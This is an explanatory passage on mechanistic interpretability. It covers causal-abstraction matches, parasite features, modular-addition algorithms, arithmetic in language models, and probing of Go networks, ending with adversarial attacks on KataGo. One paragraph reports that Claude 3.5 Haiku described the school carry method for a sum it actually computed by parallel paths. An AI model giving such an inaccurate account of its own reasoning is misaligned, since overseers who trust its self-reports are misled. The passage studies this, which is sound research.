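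The general proof is similar. Each layer retains everything about the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute any variable in any algorithm. Each output can be reached from every layer, so the map can convert the result of a swap into activations that produce the prescribed answer. This argument resembles Putnam's argument about rocks but is stronger, because it works even if the mapping must also hold under changes.

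### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. They tested language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses that order to pick the right one.

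For their most complex map, the researchers used an invertible neural network with eight layers. With it, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, with random weights. Untrained models can't do the task, so they violate the fifth assumption, and the result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. Since these models had learned nothing, the algorithm must have come from training the map.

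On the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, whereas the eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. The linear maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own, which began to improve at around training step 3,000. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

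Even complex maps sometimes failed. In the pair-comparison task, one of three candidate algorithms stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every type of map, though the researchers suspect that their map was too small. In the names task, a map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with different names.

### What a match is supposed to explain

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They define implementation as causal abstraction under some allowed class of maps, and they would say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very strange. Even such a map gives control over the network, because it specifies how to change the activations so that the network behaves as if a variable in the algorithm had changed. But they hold that some true claims of this sort don't explain much.

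They judge an explanation by how well it predicts behavior in new circumstances. Suppose a child correctly compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgments, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If she can't, she may have learned something narrower. Similarly, a variable found in a network should take the right value on inputs that weren't used to find it. The maps that failed on new names don't meet this standard.

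This is a good answer for someone who wants to predict what a network will do next. It is less useful to the bank's customer, who is asking about a payment that one fixed network has already scored. Geiger and his coauthors find it hard to see what one could demand beyond a causal match when there is a single network with a fixed set of inputs and outputs, and the theorem shows that every algorithm has such a match.

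Another response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. One argument for linear maps is that each layer begins with weighted sums, so it can easily extract anything a linear map can. If researchers need a deep network to recover a variable, the next layer probably can't recover it in one step. Researchers have also used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment and many other tasks.

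Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols and record each symbol's position by the size of the activations rather than their direction. They knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. Still, researchers who use only linear maps to discover how a network stores its variables assume from the start that the storage is linear. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that assumption in the names task but say they can't justify it formally, and they recommend deciding case by case.

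### Parasite features

Requiring linear maps doesn't solve the problem, since the map used to find y + z in the adding network was linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar false matches occur in real language models. A parasite feature links two directions in activation space that are unrelated in the network's own computation. Inputs with and without some property differ along the first direction, and moving activations along the second changes the output. In the adding network, t corresponded to the first direction and z to the second.

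The researchers illustrate this with an absurd rule under which a sentence about a man takes the verb "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". If a language model had an extra unit that recorded the subject's gender but had no outgoing weights, a map could link that unit to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping the linked value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man would then change "is" to "are". In Pythia-1B, a linear map could produce this effect without an added unit, although the model doesn't choose verbs by gender.

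They also proved that an invertible linear map can make such a link whenever both directions exist and the inputs are separated well enough along the first. A similar proof covers rotations under stricter conditions.

Unlike the gender rule, their second case is a plausible explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. It might use the school method, in which 27 + 64 requires carrying a one and 18 + 11 doesn't. If so, replacing the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues let the map do slightly more, stretching or skewing two of the rotated numbers, and the swaps became much more successful.

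They then examined those two numbers. Sums with and without a carry differed clearly along one direction. Moving the activations along a second direction, at right angles to the first, changed the answer by 10, but in ordinary runs the two kinds of sum didn't differ along this second direction. For comparison, the researchers looked at something Pythia-1B really does, which is match verbs to singular and plural subjects. There, each input already lay in the region that led to its own output.

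Deleting the two-number part lowered the network's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. Language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof that Llama doesn't rely on the two-number part. The researchers could also link the carry signal to changes of amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition needs.

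The successful swaps also worked on sums that the researchers had left out of the map's training, so testing on new inputs of the same kind doesn't detect a parasite feature. Researchers also have to check whether the network needs the supposed variable, and whether the variable's value in ordinary runs already agrees with the output. The first check reveals the false match in the adding network. If we set t to 0, the network still gets every sum right, so it can't be using t to compute y + z.

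### Many explanations of one small network

The adding network fitted two algorithms perfectly, one that computes x + y first and one that computes y + z first. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the data can't determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations of networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to compute XOR with only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try nearly every possible explanation.

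The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task on their own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's units could stand for logical operations such as AND and OR in about 536 ways. The researchers then started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways to assign variables to units with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

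These totals overstate the disagreement about algorithms, because they count the same algorithm in two sets of units as two explanations. A network with spare units may well run the same algorithm in several places. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from small random noise the researchers added, so few swaps could rule out an explanation. But neither point removes the basic problem that two different algorithms each passed every test.

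The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had fewer units to spare for each. The same effect might reduce the number in large models, which do many things, but nobody can list every circuit in a large model to check.

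Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions. An engineer may likewise accept any explanation that helps predict and control a network's behavior. But the difference does matter to someone who claims that a network computes 2(x + 1) rather than 2x + 2.

### Algorithms that fit only some of the time

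Researchers can also have the opposite problem: no candidate fits well. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. At each of its 12 layers, they used rotations to look for seven possible variables: the three numbers, the three sums of two numbers, and the total.

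Up to layer 4, researchers could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet added anything. At layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, the sums of two numbers fitted partly. The best fit was x + y, probably because the model can use x when it processes y, but not z, which comes later. The total had a perfect IIA at every layer, even before any addition, because a part that holds all three numbers separately passes the same test as one that holds their sum.

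An IIA of 70% could mean that the model follows the algorithm on only some inputs, or that it does something else that often gives the same result. Pîslar and colleagues pursue the first possibility by combining algorithms, for example using x + y as the intermediate variable for some inputs and y + z for others. Inputs that fit none of the algorithms get no intermediate variable. Researchers can then choose between explaining many inputs roughly and explaining fewer inputs accurately. At each level of accuracy, the combinations explained more inputs than single algorithms did, for both addition and a logic task.

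This may be closer to what GPT-2 does, but a combination of algorithms can also fit the network's behavior more easily. If every input could have its own algorithm, the combination would be little better than a table of answers, so the improvement in fit is most convincing when a few algorithms cover many inputs.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks work the same way without saying what that way is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network, judging likeness by how well a linear function converts one set of activations into the other. If both networks use the same method,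 the variant should be closer only about half the time. With p as the share of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

The score is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the network's own variant is always closer.

The researchers tested this on networks they had written by hand, so they knew which method each one used. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list first and two counted, and the researchers made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks that used the same method had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the scores also reflected how similar two different methods were.

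They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the similarity within families holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the findings to one many times larger.

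The method still has some of the earlier difficulties. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of each model mattered for the task. They relied on circuits that others had found, but a network may have many such circuits. They also judged similarity by linear functions, which again assumes that networks store their variables linearly.

Morrison's 100 networks might be a harder test than sorting and counting. He and his coauthors grouped the networks by learning speed, but the networks' activations didn't reflect those groups. A comparison of activations might therefore treat 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) as the same method.

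## Have algorithms been found inside trained networks?

The surest way to know which algorithm a network implements is to choose its weights by hand. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, did this for sorting. His building block puts two numbers in order using ReLUs:

larger of x and y = y + max(0, x − y)

smaller of x and y = y − max(0, y − x)

If x is 7 and y is 4, the first formula gives 4 + 3 = 7 and the second gives 4 − 0 = 4. Four hidden units are enough for both formulas.

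Merge sort's next comparison depends on the results of earlier ones, which is awkward for a fixed forward pass. Huybrechs therefore used bitonic sort, which always compares the same positions. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, the first round orders the first pair upwards and the second pair downwards, giving 1, 3, 4, 2. The second round compares the first number with the third and the second with the fourth, giving 1, 2, 4, 3. The third round orders both pairs upwards, giving 1, 2, 3, 4.

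Each round takes one hidden layer. Huybrechs's largest network sorts 16,384 numbers exactly in 105 rounds, with about four times as many comparisons as merge sort would need. Only 15.4 million of its 112 billion weights are nonzero. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non--Local Tasks* (2021) describes a much smaller network that sorts three numbers with 72 weights.

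ReLU networks can't run every program exactly, because their output never jumps. For example, a rule might score a payment 0.95 if it comes within an hour of another one, and 0 otherwise. A network can only approximate the jump at the one-hour mark with a steep slope.

So weights can encode a textbook algorithm. But gradient descent only tries to lower the loss, so it might never find one.

### Addition on a clock face

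The best-known trained network whose algorithm researchers have worked out does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, the fixed number is 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with 113 as the fixed number. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

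They concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this in three steps, where w is an angle that the network uses for each step of 1:

1. It looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and the same for the second number, b. These values are part of the numbers' embeddings.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

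   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c a score, and the highest score wins:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30°. So 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The second step gives a cosine of 0·(−0.87) − (−1)·0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1)·(−0.87) + 0·0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. In the third step, 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbor 3 gets 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

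With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbors are much closer together, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, nearly the same as the right answer's 1. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles at once, on which a step of 1 covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the basic angle of 360°/113. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, so its total is 5 if they count equally. The next number scores 0.71 on the first circle but below zero on the other four, so its total is about −2.

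### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the weights, without having to train a map. The weights rise and fall in regular waves as the input number increases. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embeddings, and the later layers significantly used five of them. The weights from the hidden units to the output depended almost entirely on ten directions in activation space, two for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, a cosine or sine of the summed angle explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations.

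They then replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. With only the ten directions, it did slightly better than the intact network. The supposed carry in Llama 3.1 8B failed this sort of test, since deleting it hardly mattered.

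The account is incomplete. The other 79 hidden units fit a single frequency less well, and the clock formula explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network was small and had only one task.

Before it learned this algorithm, the network memorized the answers to all the training pairs but still failed on most other pairs. The waves built up between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, with no visible change in accuracy on either set. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after that, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The training procedure included a penalty on large weights, and without this or a similar penalty the network never switched from the memorized answers to the much shorter algorithm.

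*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model had learned to do modular addition with pictures of the numbers.

### The clock and the pizza

The clock method uses attention to multiply values from one number by values from the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues fixed all the attention shares at the same value, so the network could only add activations and apply ReLUs. It still learned modular addition, this time with 59 numbers, using a method they named the pizza.

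The pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is halfway from the center to 7. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is also towards 7, while that of 11 and 3 is towards 1. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7. To get the sum, the network therefore only has to identify the midpoint's line. It has to treat both ends of the line alike, which takes an absolute value, and two ReLUs can compute that: |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

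This method has a blind spot. The pairs 9 and 3 and 8 and 2 have different sums, but both midpoints are at the center of the clock. More generally, the scores get weaker as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 9 and 5, the extra factor is |cos 60°| = 0.5.

Both networks answered every pair correctly, but the clock and pizza formulas predict different scores. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network got only 32.8% of the sums right with a single circle but 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The ordinary transformer got 100% with three circles.

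The researchers also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Networks with more attention learned the clock algorithm and those with less learned the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them, though some networks may have used both. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left it to future work to explain how those networks add.

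### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from several remainders. For example, 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4. On a 12-hour clock, the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave 2 when divided by 3, and the hours 2, 6 and 10 leave 2 when divided by 4. Only 2 is in both lists, so the answer is 2.

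A prime number such as 59 can't be split up like this. In the researchers' account, each hidden unit instead responds to a range of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and only the right answer is in the range for every circle. The theory predicts that the number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Their trained networks fitted this prediction well, with or without attention.

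Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm should include. Selection sort and merge sort are also the same if we describe both as "compare pairs of names until the list is in order". The description shared by the clock and the pizza is informative, since it correctly predicts the number of circles. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether the distance between the two inputs matters.

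In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the totals that the hidden units receive before applying their ReLUs formed the flat disc that the pizza method predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

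If that also holds for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, their account of the second step is wrong. Most of their evidence would still be valid, because the pizza method also produces the sine and cosine of the summed angle by the time the hidden units have applied their ReLUs. Even so, researchers were still arguing about the middle step of a one-layer network two years after its algorithm was reported.

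### How language models add

Researchers had some early success finding algorithms in small transformers trained only on sums. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that such a transformer processes the digits of long numbers in parallel and uses different algorithms for different positions. Language models are far larger than these transformers, and they learn to add as a by-product of predicting text.

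In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which describes how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute network, with units that are easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the model. They then traced which units influenced the answer and tested their conclusions by changing activations in the model itself.

They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that it ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. This method doesn't need to carry a one, because the estimate settles the tens digit. If the estimate were too vague, the answer would probably be wrong by exactly 10.

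When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in whatever way lowered the loss, so its description is poor evidence of the steps it used. The tracing method is also limited, because the substitute network only approximates the model. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

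In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the hidden units that matter most for arithmetic in several open language models, including Llama 3. Many of these units responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers being within a certain range, and made answers that fit the pattern more likely. When the researchers sorted the units by type of pattern, the types together explained most of the models' accuracy. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than robust algorithms or memorized answers.

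### Is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

A collection of separate patterns is an algorithm by the definition used so far. Its steps are to check each pattern in turn, add a vote for every answer that fits it, and return the answer with the most votes. It might not be an algorithm for addition, though, since the votes will sometimes pick the wrong number. Nikankin and colleagues were looking for a method that works for any two numbers, and they are right that such a collection doesn't guarantee one.

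The contrast with Anthropic's account may also be smaller than it looks. A unit that raises the score of every answer between 88 and 97 helps to estimate the sum, and one that raises the score of every answer ending in 5 helps to find the last digit. With enough units of both kinds, the bag of heuristics amounts to the two-path method. If McCracken and colleagues are right, the modular addition network works in a similar way, because each of its units only narrows down the answer.

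These cases differ in how long a description of the network has to be. In the modular network, a few frequencies and one type of formula describe most of the hidden units, so someone who understands ten units can predict what the next hundred will do. If every unit in a language model has its own range and exceptions, a description has to list the units one by one.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests that language models' arithmetic has more structure than a loose collection of patterns. When asked "What month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B apparently numbers August as 8 and adds 6 to get 14, rather than using a circle of months. Later layers then convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied activations from the middle of the network while it was processing this question into a run on an ordinary sum, the model answered 14.

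Copying in the other direction, from ordinary sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours, gave the matching month, day or hour at least 40% of the time. The model also often computed the right total for a question about months but failed to turn it into the right month.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, takes this as evidence of a general and reliable algorithm, and so as a reason to trust the model on additions it hasn't seen. The result shows that the model reuses one component for several tasks, which a separate set of memorized answers for each task wouldn't explain. But it shows only where the 14 is, not how the model computed it, and the shared component could itself be a bag of heuristics. The researchers also used distributed alignment search, so the result is worth checking for parasite features.

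Researchers still disagree about the details. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) observes that some treat arithmetic in language models as exact steps on symbols, while others emphasize weak points, such as how few digits ahead the models use to work out a carry. It proposes that the carry is a continuous quantity that the network rounds imperfectly, rather than a yes-or-no value. If so, researchers who look for a unit or direction that is either on or off may be looking for the wrong thing.

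### Extracting a program

All these results took specialists months of work. Some researchers have tried to automate the process and turn a trained network into ordinary code. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this idea to work in the 1990s that converted recurrent networks into finite automata.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues took it up again in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). Suppose a recurrent network adds two binary numbers digit by digit, starting from the right. Its hidden state is a list of decimals, but in a well-trained network these lists may fall into two tight clusters, one for "carry a one" and one for "carry nothing". A program can label the clusters 1 and 0, and record what the network outputs and which cluster comes next for each pair of digits. With two clusters and four possible pairs, the record has only eight rows. A search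 for short formulas that fit these rows then finds

output digit = remainder of (digit 1 + digit 2 + carry) divided by 2

along with a similar rule for the next carry. The result is a few lines of Python that people can read and test.

The method produced a working program for 32 of 62 tasks. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write programs for the same tasks, it solved 30, but it failed 13 of the tasks that the method solved. About half is a respectable success rate for a fully automatic method, but these were small networks doing tasks for which people could have written a program anyway. The method also depends on hidden states that fall into a simple pattern. A hidden state that summarizes months of someone's card payments may vary continuously along many dimensions, in which case there would be no short list of clusters to label.

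### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They trained their models on Python code, then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task.

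One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model's first layer computes two values, one for whether a symbol is a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention step uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This is an algorithm in the everyday sense, and the researchers traced it through a handful of units and connections.

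On average, the parts the researchers found in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss. But the researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. They have also had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the roughly 7 billion weights in Antom's fraud model.

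One can also limit the activations instead of the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 hidden units, but only the eight most active pass anything on at each step. To measure how readable the units were, they had another language model describe what activates each one and then use the description to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

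For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but 11 hidden units turned off, "eat" kept 95% of that probability. One of the 11 seems to represent hunger, and forcing its activation strongly negative made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. In 14 of 15 other examples, 50 or fewer units were enough to do the same as the 11 did here.

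These results are easy to overrate. With the 11 units turned off, "eat" still had a fifth of its original probability, so other units can also produce the word. More importantly, each circuit explains only one word in one sentence. Even a large collection of such circuits isn't a general procedure for continuing a story.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start from an algorithm instead of looking for one afterwards. Their task is to recognize textures, such as types of material in photographs. They set the network's initial weights so that it exactly carries out the scattering transform, a known procedure that measures how strongly an image varies at different scales and in different directions, and then averages the results. They then train the network on real images, with a penalty for moving away from the initial weights:

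total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (distance from the initial weights)²

A larger λ keeps the network closer to the original algorithm. The researchers also proved a limit on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. For a fixed design, this limit depends mainly on the distance the weights have moved divided by the square root of the number of training images. Staying close to the algorithm therefore helps most when there are few training images.

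The experiments supported this. On four sets of images, the method was more accurate than the alternatives when there was very little training data. On the set that least resembled textures, a rival design became more accurate as the amount of data grew. The method also requires a known algorithm that already does much of the task, and Zhang and colleagues say that it mainly suits classification.

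A network's algorithm can change even if its weights stay close to their initial values. Changing one weight was enough to make the counting network for XOR compute something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore also inspected the trained filters, which still looked much like the original ones. But training had let the network combine information from different color channels, which the original algorithm processes separately.

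## What do Go-playing networks compute inside?

Researchers who looked for addition inside networks already knew several ways to add, but nobody has a written procedure for judging a Go position, so it is less clear what to look for in a Go network. Some researchers have started from the concepts that Go players use, and others from a kind of position that even the strongest programs badly misjudge.

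### Words that Go players use

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used about 10,000 games that volunteers had commented on move by move to help weaker players improve. They recorded which of 30 common Go terms, such as "ko", "eye" and "atari" (a threat to capture on the next move), each comment contained. They then ran the positions through two policy networks, one trained to imitate people's moves and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained through self-play. For every layer, they trained linear probes to predict from the activations which terms the comment on each position contained.

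They scored each probe on pairs of positions, where the comment on one used the term and the comment on the other didn't. The score is how often the probe ranked the first position higher, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
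| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Up | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Comments are noisy labels because a reviewer rarely points out an eye that both players can see, so Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board itself. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98 in the two networks. The patterns were easiest to read from the early layers, and the reviewers' words from the later ones.

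The probes also did well on some ordinary words that the researchers had included for comparison, so high scores alone don't establish that the later layers contain a Go player's more abstract concepts. "Opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "eye", presumably because reviewers tend to use the word in certain situations. A probe may likewise predict "ko" from whatever usually makes a reviewer mention a ko. Tomlin and colleagues describe the method as correlational, so it doesn't show whether the networks use this information to choose moves.

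### Rewriting a rating as simple rules

A second approach is to express the value network's rating as a sum of effects, each of which depends on a few stones. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried this with KataGo. They converted White's estimated chance of winning, p, into v = log(p/(1 − p)), removed stones from the board and ran the network again. For two stones, A and B, the joint effect is

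effect of A and B together = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

Suppose v is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 1.5 with both. The joint effect, which is the part of the rating that requires both stones, is then 1.0. The researchers used a similar formula for larger sets of stones, and another formula for effects that require at least one stone from a set.

The researchers studied only ten stones per board, five of each color, and left the others in place, because ten stones already have 1,024 subsets and each further stone doubles the number. Most subsets had almost no effect, and about 100 to 250 effects were usually enough to explain the rating of one board.

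Professional players could make sense of some of the results. In one position, adding a stone to a formation lowered its value to White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results confused them. One set of three stones favored White by 1.00, while another set with two of the same stones favored Black by 1.15.

A list of two hundred effects for ten stones on a single board explains little, and the effects that involve many stones tend not to carry over to other boards. With all the subsets included, this form can match any function of ten stones exactly, so a close match doesn't show that the network works with such rules. It is more informative that so few effects were enough, although Zhou and colleagues chose the decomposition to make the effects as sparse as possible. In Marr's terms, their list describes the top level but not the steps that produce the rating.

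### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Ladders are a better place to look for steps, because people know an algorithm for them, which is to play out the chase and see who wins. AlphaGo and KataGo get the results of ladders from hand-written code, but Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, does not. Its network receives only the stones from the last eight positions and whose turn it is, so anything it computes about ladders must come from its trained weights.

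In 2023, researchers examined this network without its tree search. The network has 40 blocks of two convolutional layers each, and every block adds its results to 256 channels. Each channel is a 19 × 19 grid with one activation for each point on the board. Many channels keep the same role through much of the network. For example, channel 166 looks like a map of the best moves, and the resemblance grows from block to block.

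The weights near the output show that the network rates the option of passing mainly from activations along the top edge of the board, and that it shifts some channels down a row to make room for them. The third row from the bottom also contributes. The researchers therefore predicted that a position whose best moves were in that row would get a higher probability of passing than the same position rotated or reflected, although the two are equivalent in Go. The probability was two to three times as high.

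For the ladder study, the researchers made 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder and the attacker to move. One board in each pair also had a ladder breaker, a lone defender's stone further along the ladder's path that would save the fleeing group. The network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, averaging on a log scale.

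The researchers then used activation patching. They copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it, and measured how much of the difference this produced:

effect = (log probability after patching − log probability without breaker) / (log probability with breaker − log probability without breaker)

Copying only channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. Applied to the averages, this would lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%, even though there was no breaker on the board. Copying the next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower the probability only to about 27%. Channel 118 in five blocks consists of 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks produce.

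Channel 118 seems to register whether a breaker is on the relevant diagonal, regardless of whether there is a ladder. When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder disappeared, the network's move probabilities changed completely but channel 118 hardly changed. Other parts of the network must detect the ladder and combine the two facts.

The timing also suggests that the network scans the diagonal for a stone rather than playing out the chase. A block's two convolutional layers can pass information at most two lines across the board. In one of the researchers' examples, information about the breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and channel 118 differed clearly between the two boards almost as soon as that was possible. That left few extra layers for playing out the chase, in which every move depends on the one before.

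Scanning is enough for simple breakers, but more complicated arrangements of stones can also break a ladder. The network was less accurate on ladders that started shorter or longer than the two starting lengths the researchers used, although playing the ladder out would work for any length. The researchers suspect that long ladders are rare in the training games because players seldom play them out.

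Much of the computation remains unexplained. The researchers traced channel 118 back to 154 block-channel combinations, but these reproduced only 31.5% of the ladder effect, less than half of the 79.9%. The information spreads widely after the first five blocks. The network has 10,240 block-channel combinations, and the researchers didn't try to map all those that matter for ladders because the map would have been huge and hard to interpret. They also studied ladders running in only one of the four diagonal directions, and the network appears to use separate channels for the others.

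The study found an intermediate value and showed that the network uses it, which is more than the probes for Go terms could show. It didn't find the steps that compute this value.

### Beating KataGo with a ring of stones

The worst known failure of Go programs involves groups that form a loop. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained another.

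The second attacker used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training had taken. It plays so badly that a novice among the researchers beat it, but it beat KataGo most of the time:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

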